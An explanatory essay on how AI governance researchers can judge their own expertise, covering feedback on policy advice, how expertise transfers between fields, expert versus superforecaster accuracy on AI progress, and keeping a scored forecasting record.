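Private advice to officials gives less feedback. CeSIA's co-founder says outsiders can't see about 70% of its work, much of which consists of memos written for a single policymaker. One of his main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. He takes seriously an objection from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, who argues that officials tend to cite language that was already politically acceptable. An adviser who tries to maximise citations could therefore learn to recommend what governments were about to do anyway.

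A commenter who works in French AI policy objects that nothing corrects mistakes in work done out of public view. Nobody criticises a bad private memo, so its writer may never learn that it was bad. The official who received it may stop answering the writer, and possibly other organisations too, but the writer might reasonably blame the silence on a busy week or a change of minister.

Praise from peers is easier to get and often less useful. CeSIA found that most of the likes on its LinkedIn posts came from people already in its own community, and that only direct messages had reached policymakers. Even sincere praise from a few colleagues may mean little. In their small TASTE study, Baig, Joren and Benton found that AI safety researchers choosing between research proposals agreed with each other only about half the time, roughly what random choices would produce.

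Funding may reflect the same opinions. A foundation that shares an organisation's theory will probably like its plans, so a renewed grant may only repeat the original agreement. CeSIA's co-founder also suspects that funders favour work they can see. If so, an organisation that treats grants as feedback will learn to do visible work, whether or not that work does more good.

Citations and appointments can show influence. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank that studied controls on AI hardware exports before most politicians were interested. Its researchers testified to Congress, and its founding director became an adviser to the president. This is good evidence that CSET chose a subject policymakers later cared about, but not that its advice reduced any risk. The same guide says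 people usually can't tell whether research affected a policy, or whether the policy was good overall. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns future officials that they will face the same uncertainty about policies they help to enact.

### When the cues go out of date

AI changes quickly enough that lessons from a few years ago can become wrong. Suppose experience loses half its relevance every two years, so that a two-year-old case teaches half as much about today as a new one and a four-year-old case a quarter as much. Someone who gets r cases a year, with a half-life of h years, can then never have more than the equivalent of

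r × h / ln 2

up-to-date cases, however long she works. At five calls a year, the limit is about 14. At four experiments a week, it is about 600. The policy analyst who needed 36 years to prove her skill would therefore never get there, because her old results would lose relevance too quickly. If the researcher's experience has a half-life of only six months, her limit falls to 150, which is also too low.

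The half-lives are invented, and different cues go out of date at different rates. In governance, the way a committee handles amendments may barely change for a decade, while knowledge of which officials matter can become useless overnight. CeSIA's co-founder admits that access to ministers' advisers may disappear on election day. In research, an engineer's habit of checking the data first should stay useful for years, but her sense of which training method works best may not hold for the next generation of models, or even when she moves from a small model to a large one.

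Timetables also change. When the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, analysts who had relied on the original schedule had to correct their forecasts. Their understanding of how companies would respond may also be out of date, since companies will be selling different systems by then.

Rapid change also removes some of the checks that help researchers learn. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the field moves too fast for peer-reviewed journals, so researchers publish preprints instead. This gets results out sooner, but researchers may lose detailed criticism from outside reviewers with no stake in the project.

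García Martínez deals with change by keeping about 80% of her pitch the same and using the rest to try new arguments. She avoids building the pitch around current events, because questions about them soon fade. Trying new arguments suits a job with two meetings a week, since she can find out within a month or two whether a new example works. An analyst who makes five judgment calls a year has too few to use one as an experiment.

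An AI policy analyst can test whether her knowledge of AI is current by forecasting its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast that year's AI developments, including revenue and use in cyberattacks. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, came 14th. A good score on such questions suggests that an analyst's knowledge of AI isn't badly out of date, though she could still be wrong about what a law would do.

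## Whether expertise carries over from one field to another

An analyst who forecasts AI progress well has shown she understands the technology, and many people who advise governments on AI have a similar background. Suppose Priya, the machine-learning researcher who studied false answers in language models, leaves her laboratory to advise a parliamentary committee. How useful her skill will be to the committee depends on what it consists of.

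Part of Priya's expertise is knowledge, such as roughly what it costs to train a large model and how easily a user can remove its safeguards. These facts remain true in a committee room. She also has habits that aren't tied to a subject, such as thinking in probabilities and asking what result would change her mind, though she may forget to use them in unfamiliar surroundings. The rest is recognition, such as immediately sensing that a graph of a model's training errors looks wrong. Recognition depends on cues stored from earlier cases, so it is the part most tied to her field. Ten years of looking at such graphs won't help her notice that a committee chair has quietly dropped a bill.

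### Chess positions and Soviet farms

Chess research shows how narrow expert recognition can be. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. For positions from real games, a master placed about 16 of roughly 25 pieces correctly, while a beginner placed about four. When the pieces were placed randomly, the master did no better than the beginner. The study compared only three players, and later research found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, but most of their advantage disappears without familiar patterns.

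Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and Kahneman and Klein report that strong players need about ten years to learn that many, or roughly 14 to 27 a day. Nobody has counted the patterns an experienced parliamentary negotiator knows, but a researcher who becomes a negotiator at 40 is unlikely to learn them in a few months.

James Voss and colleagues (1983), in *Problem-Solving Skill in the Social Sciences*, studied a task closer to policy work. They asked people to imagine running the Soviet ministry of agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and to think aloud as they worked out how to raise production. The participants included political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, students taking a course on Soviet politics, and chemistry professors.

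The Soviet specialists spent about a quarter of their answers defining the problem. They discussed the history of Soviet farming, why earlier reforms had failed, and what communist ideology and the bureaucracy would allow. They then tended to trace the poor harvests to a general cause, such as too little investment, and to argue at length for a broad remedy. The students spent almost no time defining the problem. They listed separate causes, such as a shortage of fertiliser or old machinery, and proposed a fix for each without saying much about whether it would work.

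The chemistry professors approached the problem much as the students did. Their careers solving difficult problems didn't lead them to consider what a Soviet minister could do. Even a chemist who reasons carefully can't ask why an earlier reform failed if she has never heard of it.

Voss and colleagues compared how people reasoned, and nobody tried the proposed reforms, so the study doesn't show that the specialists' plans would have raised harvests. Tetlock's hedgehogs also built long arguments around a single cause, and they forecast badly. His well-read non-specialists forecast about as well as specialists. A chemist who followed the news might therefore have predicted the next Soviet harvest as well as a specialist but been unable to design a workable reform.

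### Who predicted AI progress better

Forecasts about AI can test whether good forecasting habits make up for limited knowledge of a subject. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's 2025 announcement lists 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, but its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters.

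According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025, and on these superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

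The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
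| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability. The experts' probability for each outcome divided by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that outcome favours the experts. For MMLU, the ratio is 25 / 7.2, or about 3.5. If the outcomes were independent, the overall odds in the experts' favour would be the product of all four ratios, about 65 to 1. They weren't independent, because rapid improvement in AI models helped to produce all four. If we treat them as a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

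The experts may also have benefited from optimism about technology. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts who tend to expect fast progress in their own field would forecast well when progress is fast and badly when it is slow, even if they had no insight into which fields would speed up.

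Knowledge of AI could still explain part of the gap. Most educated people have followed politics in the news for decades, so Tetlock's non-specialists already knew a lot about the countries they were asked to judge. Far fewer people had followed language models closely by October 31, 2022, the last day forecasters could revise their answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. A superforecaster who looked up how often AI had met ambitious targets would have found a poor guide to the next three years.

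The overall tie is also hard to interpret because the groups didn't work separately. The tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts, so superforecasters could learn from the experts and the experts could pick up some of the superforecasters' habits. Each group might have done worse alone. Even after months of discussion, the superforecasters remained much more doubtful about AI than the experts.

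Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no sign that they beat the trend rule.

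Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on humanity's long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried than the least accurate. The scores therefore give a minister little reason to prefer either side's view of the risk of an AI catastrophe later this century.

### The expert panel since 2025

The institute now runs a longer study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the organisers sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy experts from non-governmental organisations. This makes the panel a good guide to the advice governments are likely to hear, but the experts' prominence doesn't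 guarantee that their forecasts are accurate.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic difference between the beliefs of the policy professionals and computer scientists on its panel. Training in machine learning therefore doesn't seem to give people a very different view of where AI is heading. But the policy professionals may have learned what they know from the computer scientists, in which case their agreement adds little independent evidence.

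Experts have continued to underestimate some kinds of AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The miss was still large, since the median expert had expected that score to take about five years.

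Forecasts over shorter periods can be much better. In Epoch AI's survey about 2025, the median forecast for a test of extremely difficult math was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median forecasts for simple computer tasks and a cybersecurity test were too low, by about 13 and 20 percentage points respectively. Some of the large errors in the 2022 tournament may therefore reflect how far ahead people had to forecast, and not only what they knew.

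It is not yet clear from the panel whether experts or superforecasters have been more accurate since 2022. When they disagree, experts usually predict faster progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet identified its most accurate panellists when it published the programming results. The superforecasters have meanwhile moved towards the experts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how people who took part in both 2025 and 2026 rated AI's likely impact by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

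| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. We would expect this if superforecasters' habit of revising their estimates had carried over to AI and the evidence favoured the experts. But nobody will know until 2040 which group was closer, and both could have moved too far.

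On policy, the panel offers even less evidence about who forecasts better. In May and June 2026, panelists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030, so those two forecasts will receive the same score.

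Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as the restriction panellists were forecasting because the models were already public. Panellists who expected a restriction soon had stressed how dangerous AI was becoming and pointed to the European Commission's new powers. Those who expected a later date had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it. The order fits both arguments, since the technology did alarm a government, but the government acted after release. A forecaster needed to understand both AI and governments to predict this.

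### The case for technical expertise in government

People who want more technical experts in government can point to rules that nobody knows how to enforce. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compares policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical methods available at the time. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report plans to train certain powerful models, but the government had no way to verify whether a company was training one. One proposed solution was to build chips that report how many calculations they perform.

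They found similar gaps elsewhere. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to test them for serious risks, but no suitable tests existed for many of those risks. Under the US order, companies were also asked how they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ideas for discouraging leaks, such as marking the weights so investigators could trace them, weren't ready for use. Researchers have had two years to narrow these gaps, but a lawyer can still write a clear duty to test a model without realising that the test doesn't exist.

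Reuel and colleagues want technical experts to help governments set priorities, turn broad aims into specific rules and check compliance. They also accept that AI governance involves contested value judgments, reject purely technical solutions, and call for legal and political expertise.

### Epistemic trespassing

Technical standing can also earn people more trust on policy than they deserve. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the Nobel Peace Prize, and who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease against the judgment of most medical experts. Neither prize was evidence that he understood medicine, but his fame helped him find an audience for his medical advice.

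Ballantyne observes that many important questions are hybrids that no single field can answer. Whether licensing would make AI safer is one of them. Experts who take on such questions find it hard to avoid trespassing on other fields. They also find it hard to notice when they have, because they often need training in the other field to see what they have missed. An expert's skills sometimes carry over, but she needs evidence of that beyond success in her own field, which Voss's chemists also had.

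Suppose Priya tells the committee that a licensing law would drive the leading AI developers abroad. Her prediction combines several claims:

- Developers could move their training to another country.
- If they could, they would accept the loss of customers, staff and goodwill at home.
- If they were willing to go, they would find a suitable country that hadn't adopted the same rule.

Priya is an expert only on the first claim, and she may be right to be 90% sure of it. Suppose well-informed people give the second claim a 30% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if the first two are true. The probability of all three is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%. If the committee hears a distinguished researcher say she is 90% sure and applies that figure to the whole prediction, it will overestimate the risk almost sevenfold.

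The committee shouldn't ignore her, because the rest of the argument depends on training being able to move abroad. It should ask her about that claim, which she understands, and ask others about the rest. The same applies to policy experts. A lawyer who assures the committee that AI models can't yet write working computer viruses is also speaking outside her field, and her legal reputation could make a false statement sound authoritative.

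### Which governance tasks need which knowledge

People who work in AI governance can be expert at some of its tasks and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. It therefore makes more sense to ask which tasks a person can do than whether she is an AI governance expert. The table divides some common tasks by the knowledge they require. The division is a judgment, since nobody has measured how well engineers and policy specialists perform each task.

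| Task | Technical knowledge | Knowledge of institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models a rule should cover | Essential for choosing a measure that tracks what models can do | Needed to make the definition hold up in court |
| Judging a company's safety tests | Essential for seeing whether the tests could miss a danger | Needed to know whether a regulator can demand better ones |
| Checking how well a company protects its model weights | Essential | Useful for arranging access and inspections |
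| Predicting whether a bill will pass | Of little use | Essential |
| Negotiating the wording of a treaty | Useful when someone proposes a change to a technical definition | Essential |
| Predicting how an agency will enforce a rule | Useful for seeing what the agency is able to check | Essential for judging its staff, budget and political support |
| Predicting how developers will respond | Essential for seeing what they could change, and how quickly | Essential for judging penalties and the chance of getting caught |
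| Deciding how much risk to accept | Helps to estimate the risk | Shows who has the authority to decide |

Even a task that looks purely technical may need both. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common approximation for language models is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the threshold. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Priya would see at once that a developer could keep a model below the threshold and still make it more capable by letting it reason for longer before each answer, since this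 adds nothing to the training total.

She might not see the importance of the word "presumes". It lets a company above the threshold argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, so the rule's reach depends partly on how the European Commission handles such arguments. An experienced EU lawyer would look for that possibility immediately, and might also know how long the Commission usually takes to answer and whether it tends to agree.

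Priya could get much of this information by telephoning the lawyer, but she has to realise that something is wrong before she knows to call. For hybrid tasks, an office therefore needs both people to read the draft, even if one of them could answer every question the other thought to ask.

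## Training calibration and keeping a track record

An engineer and a lawyer reading the same draft rule know different things, but both can learn to state probabilities and check them against events. The best evidence that training in this skill works comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The project won the US intelligence community's 2011 to 2015 forecasting tournament, competing against four other university-based teams.

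### Training, teamwork and elite teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments inside the tournament, in which the project's researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to different conditions in the first year. Some received no training, while others took a lesson of about 45 minutes in either imagining a wider range of futures or reasoning with probabilities. Some people forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and others discussed the questions in online teams of up to 25. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could revise their forecasts until a question closed.

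Probability training and teamwork worked best, so the researchers tested both again in the second year. They also put 60 of the first year's most accurate forecasters, roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. The table gives second-year Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
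|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained individuals scored 8% better than untrained individuals, untrained teams scored 18% better, and trained teams scored 28% better. Teamwork helped more consistently than training, since trained teams did no better than untrained teams in the first and last weeks. Both benefits remained after the researchers allowed for how early people made their forecasts and how often they revised them.

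Training didn't help with every question. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. Good forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

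The largest gain came from how the project combined forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues attribute an advantage of about 10% each to better recruitment, training and teamwork, and a further 35% to the statistical method of combining forecasts. The project's formula gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50% because each person had only part of the available information. In an example from Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an average of 80% becomes 95%, and an average of 30% becomes 15%. Both changes roughly square the odds, so 4:1 becomes about 16:1. An office with several forecasters could copy this method, but a researcher working alone could not.

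### Whether superforecasters stayed good

Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that top performers defied regression to the mean two years in a row. Regression to the mean is expected because people who come top of a large contest have usually been lucky as well as skilled, so they tend to do worse the next time. Before the second year, some experts had told the project to expect nothing from its superforecasters. Yet in their first week on a question, the superforecasters were already about as accurate as people working alone were in the last week, when much more news was available.

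This is strong evidence that forecasting involves skill, because people who reached the top by luck alone would have dropped to the average. It is weaker evidence about where the skill came from, because the researchers put all of the top performers into elite teams and left none in ordinary ones for comparison. Some luck must have helped people into the top 2%, so they would probably have slipped a little if nothing else had changed. Talented colleagues, extra effort or the flattering title may have offset this decline. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so effort is a plausible part of the explanation.

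Even these well-trained forecasters were overconfident when they claimed certainty. When they said 100%, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Many had failed to go back and revise their earlier forecasts.

### What the lessons taught and how long they helped

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) followed the training through all four years. The training never took more than about an hour. Forecasters learned to start from the base rate of comparable events, average independent estimates, use statistical models where they existed, and revise as evidence came in. The lessons warned them about overconfidence and other common biases. From the third year, the lessons also covered some political science, such as the interests of powerful leaders and the influence of international institutions.

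Trained forecasters scored 10% better than untrained forecasters in the first year, 12% better in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The advantage lasted until the end of each season, about nine months after the lesson. The project revised its lessons every year and kept forecasters who returned in the same group, so the study can't show whether a single one-hour lesson helps beyond one season.

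In the final year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparable past events were more accurate than the others, while the political science principles showed no benefit. But forecasters chose which principles to use, and they may have relied on comparable events mainly when good comparisons were easy to find.

Practice had a less obvious effect. People who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Those who made more forecasts per question did better, though this may only mean that diligent people revise more often and read more. Making forecasts may therefore not improve an adviser's judgment if she never returns to them.

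The lessons carried over between political subjects. An hour of training on base rates and overconfidence improved forecasts on a mixture of questions, such as those about oil prices and Zimbabwe, without teaching any facts about them. Newer evidence suggests that the habits carry over further but can't replace knowledge of a fast-changing field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on humanity's long-term risks matched experts overall but underestimated AI progress by more. Neither study trained people on one subject and then scored them on another, so an AI governance researcher should check her calibration on AI questions, even if she has a good record on elections.

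### The claim about classified information

In November 2013, a *Washington Post* column reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. There is only weak evidence for the common retelling, in which gifted amateurs beat professionals with classified files.

The main comparison came from a study by Seth Goldstein, a manager at the intelligence research agency that ran the tournament, and his colleagues. In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' internal prediction market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. Both work for the superforecasting company Good Judgment, but they correct the popular version of the claim. The best method combined forecasts from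 superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, and nobody compared superforecasters alone with the analysts. The column appeared before a fifth of these questions had closed, so its figure may have come from other data.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, points out that the analysts' market had few trades, which makes market prices less reliable. In the study, the volunteers' market did about as well as the analysts' market, while the simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The researchers also chose the project's winning method after seeing the results, though they reported that several other methods came within 2% of it.

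The analysts may not have been answering as experts either. A commenter on the review notes that an authority on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble as a break from her usual work. The study therefore supports a narrower claim, that a large group of outsiders with a good formula for combining their forecasts can beat a thinly traded market of analysts on questions a few months ahead. This gives a ministry reason to combine its own forecasts well, but not to conclude that secret information is useless.

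### Institutions that keep score

The analysts' market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people on a classified network, but it had almost no influence on their employers' reports. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market. It never had a permanent home, and its funding ended in 2020.

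Of those interviewed, 60% gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts. Interviewees also cited decision-makers' low interest in probabilities (56%) and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were (48%). Only 8% mentioned difficulty using the system. The researchers found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so people who disliked the idea from the start may be missing.

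The British government started an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Arc Digital reports that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, or about eight each, using only public information. Even if the 200 or so regular users had made all of them, they would have averaged around 50 each, and it takes about 180 to tell a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. The government doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether its forecasters are accurate or whether ministers use their work.

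Scoring estimates could help analysts as well as expose their errors. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that many people believe critics judge US intelligence by a handful of notorious failures. Nobody can check this belief unless the agencies systematically score their estimates.

Grantmakers could track their accuracy in the same way, because every grant implies a forecast about what the recipient will achieve. A foundation that pays for a guide to AI audits could record a 70% chance that the guide will appear by 1 March. When its grants end, the foundation could compare many such forecasts with the results.

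### Whether forecasting has improved any decisions

A recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, argues that forecasting has produced little besides good scores. Its writer was once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. He estimates that funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Forecasters can't point to decisions that became demonstrably better, he writes, whereas hen welfare campaigners can point to birds that no longer live in cages.

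The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work has informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, though confidentiality prevents it from publishing most of the details. In his clearest public example, forecasters predicted that AI models would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, which partly inspired Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, to pay for better tests. He agreed with another reader's objection that influencing a decision doesn't prove the decision was good.

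Both men have a stake in the argument, and the chief executive acknowledged his. The critic is right that there is little public evidence of benefits, but that doesn't show there are none. Think tanks also struggle to prove that their advice helped. An accurate forecast can still make no difference if it doesn't move the decision-maker's estimate across the point at which she would act. For example, a minister who will prepare for a strike whenever its chance exceeds 20% gains nothing when better forecasters raise the estimate from 40% to 55%.

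Researchers could test whether forecasts change officials' decisions by giving them to some randomly chosen officials and not others. A commenter who helps run a forecasting platform for social scientists knew of no such trials, though she was working on one. She also expected that most organisations interested in forecasts would do nothing substantial with them.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a contributor to the 2025 and 2026 surveys of AI forecasts says the surveys are meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with people's expectations, and to identify who predicts it best. Their questions don't have to be useful for any particular decision. An individual researcher's record can likewise be worth keeping for what it teaches her, even if no policymaker reads it.

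### A record for an AI governance researcher

Suppose parliament has passed a law requiring outside audits of the most powerful AI models, a year later than Lena, the policy adviser, expected. On 15 January she writes down the date and a claim she is 60% confident in: "Audits will make the largest developers' models safer." Nobody can score this claim soon, if ever.

She therefore asks what would have to happen for it to be true. The regulator has to say what an audit must cover, developers have to go through with the audits, the auditors have to find something, and the developers have to act on it. She turns each step into a question that closes within 15 months. Arc Digital calls a set of questions like this a Bayesian question cluster.

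Before thinking about the details of this law, Lena looks up how often similar things have happened. She then gives her own probability. The figures in the table are invented.

| Question | Base rate | Lena's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the regulator publish its audit standard by 30 June? | 40% | 30% | Yes |
| Will at least three of the five largest developers publish an audit report by 30 September? | 50% | 60% | Yes |
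| Will any published report reveal a serious flaw, unknown to the public, by 31 December? | 25% | 40% | No |
| Will any developer delay or withdraw a model by 31 March next year and cite an audit? | 10% | 15% | No |

Each question needs a rule for settling disputes. Lena decides that "serious" means the highest category in the auditor's own report, and asks a colleague to judge unclear cases. She records two or three sentences of reasoning next to each probability. For the audit standard, she writes that the regulator has too few technical staff to finish on time, and that she would raise her probability to 50% if it hired ten more by April.

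She also writes down how the answers would affect her original claim. If audits do make models safer, she thinks there is a 50% chance that a report will reveal a serious flaw this year. If they don't, she puts it at 25%. Her forecast for the third question follows from these figures:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 40%

If a report reveals such a flaw, her confidence in the claim should rise to 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. If none does, it should fall to 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. If she records these numbers in January, she can't decide in December that she had always expected a year without discoveries.

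Lena reviews her open forecasts on the first Monday of every month. She keeps to a fixed day so that she doesn't check only when the news favors her forecasts. She writes any new estimate below the old one instead of replacing it, so she can later see whether her revisions helped.

When the last question closes, she scores her January forecasts. Her average Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.21, worse than the 0.17 the base rates would have scored. Most of the gap came from the audit standard question. In her notes she had worried about staff, but she learns that the regulator borrowed engineers from another agency, so next time she will ask about borrowed staff. Four results are far too few to show that she forecasts worse than the base rate, so she shouldn't abandon her judgment because of them.

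If Lena writes one set of four questions a month, she will have 48 forecasts a year. She can check her calibration long before she can prove her skill. If 16 of the 48 forecasts were close to 80%, about 13 of those events should happen. If nine or fewer do, she is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 3% of the time, provided the events are independent. Forecasts about the same law tend to succeed or fail together, so she should spread her questions across several laws. She can also record a language model's forecast beside her own to see whether she adds anything to it.

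### Objections to keeping score

Critics of this kind of record worry that people will ask whatever is easy to score and neglect what matters. Lena could get all four questions right and still be wrong about whether audits make models safer. She can use her January figures to choose better questions, dropping any whose answer would leave her 60% confident either way. One example is whether the regulator will redesign its website, which is easy to score but irrelevant to safety. Even the answer to her third question can move her only to 50% or 75%, so much of her uncertainty will remain however many forecasts she gets right. She also can't learn from a score how much safety would justify the cost of the audits.

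Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. If Lena tells a newspaper that the regulator has a 30% chance of meeting its deadline, embarrassed officials may hurry. She can avoid this by giving her forecasts to a colleague in a dated, sealed file and publishing them after the questions close. If she is publishing a forecast specifically to warn somebody, she should say in advance what would cancel it, such as an emergency grant to the regulator. For many questions the problem is small, because a developer is unlikely to delay a model because of one researcher's 15% forecast.

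The fear that public scores make people timid is partly justified. The Brier score itself penalizes timidity, but people can still protect their average by answering only easy questions, and an analyst may fear that her manager will remember one bad miss. Mellers and colleagues let their forecasters choose questions, and corrected for difficulty by comparing each score with other people's scores on the same question. An office can do the same and keep individual scores private, at least until people have made enough forecasts for their averages to be informative. Prizes for first place can make people too bold, since a forecaster far down the table may gamble on extreme probabilities to catch up.

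The hardest objection to answer is that accuracy over months may not extend to decades. The Good Judgment Project's questions in the first two years stayed open for at most 418 days. Tetlock's earlier research offers some reassurance, because experts who did well on short-range questions also tended to do well on questions several years ahead. There is no such evidence yet for the long-term risks of AI, and in the 2022 tournament people's short-range accuracy had almost no relation to how worried they were. Lena can add a few five-year and ten-year forecasts to her file and score them separately. Until those come due, she should present her record as evidence that she understands how regulators and developers behave this year, and tell anyone who asks about 2050 that she hasn't been tested on forecasts that far ahead.
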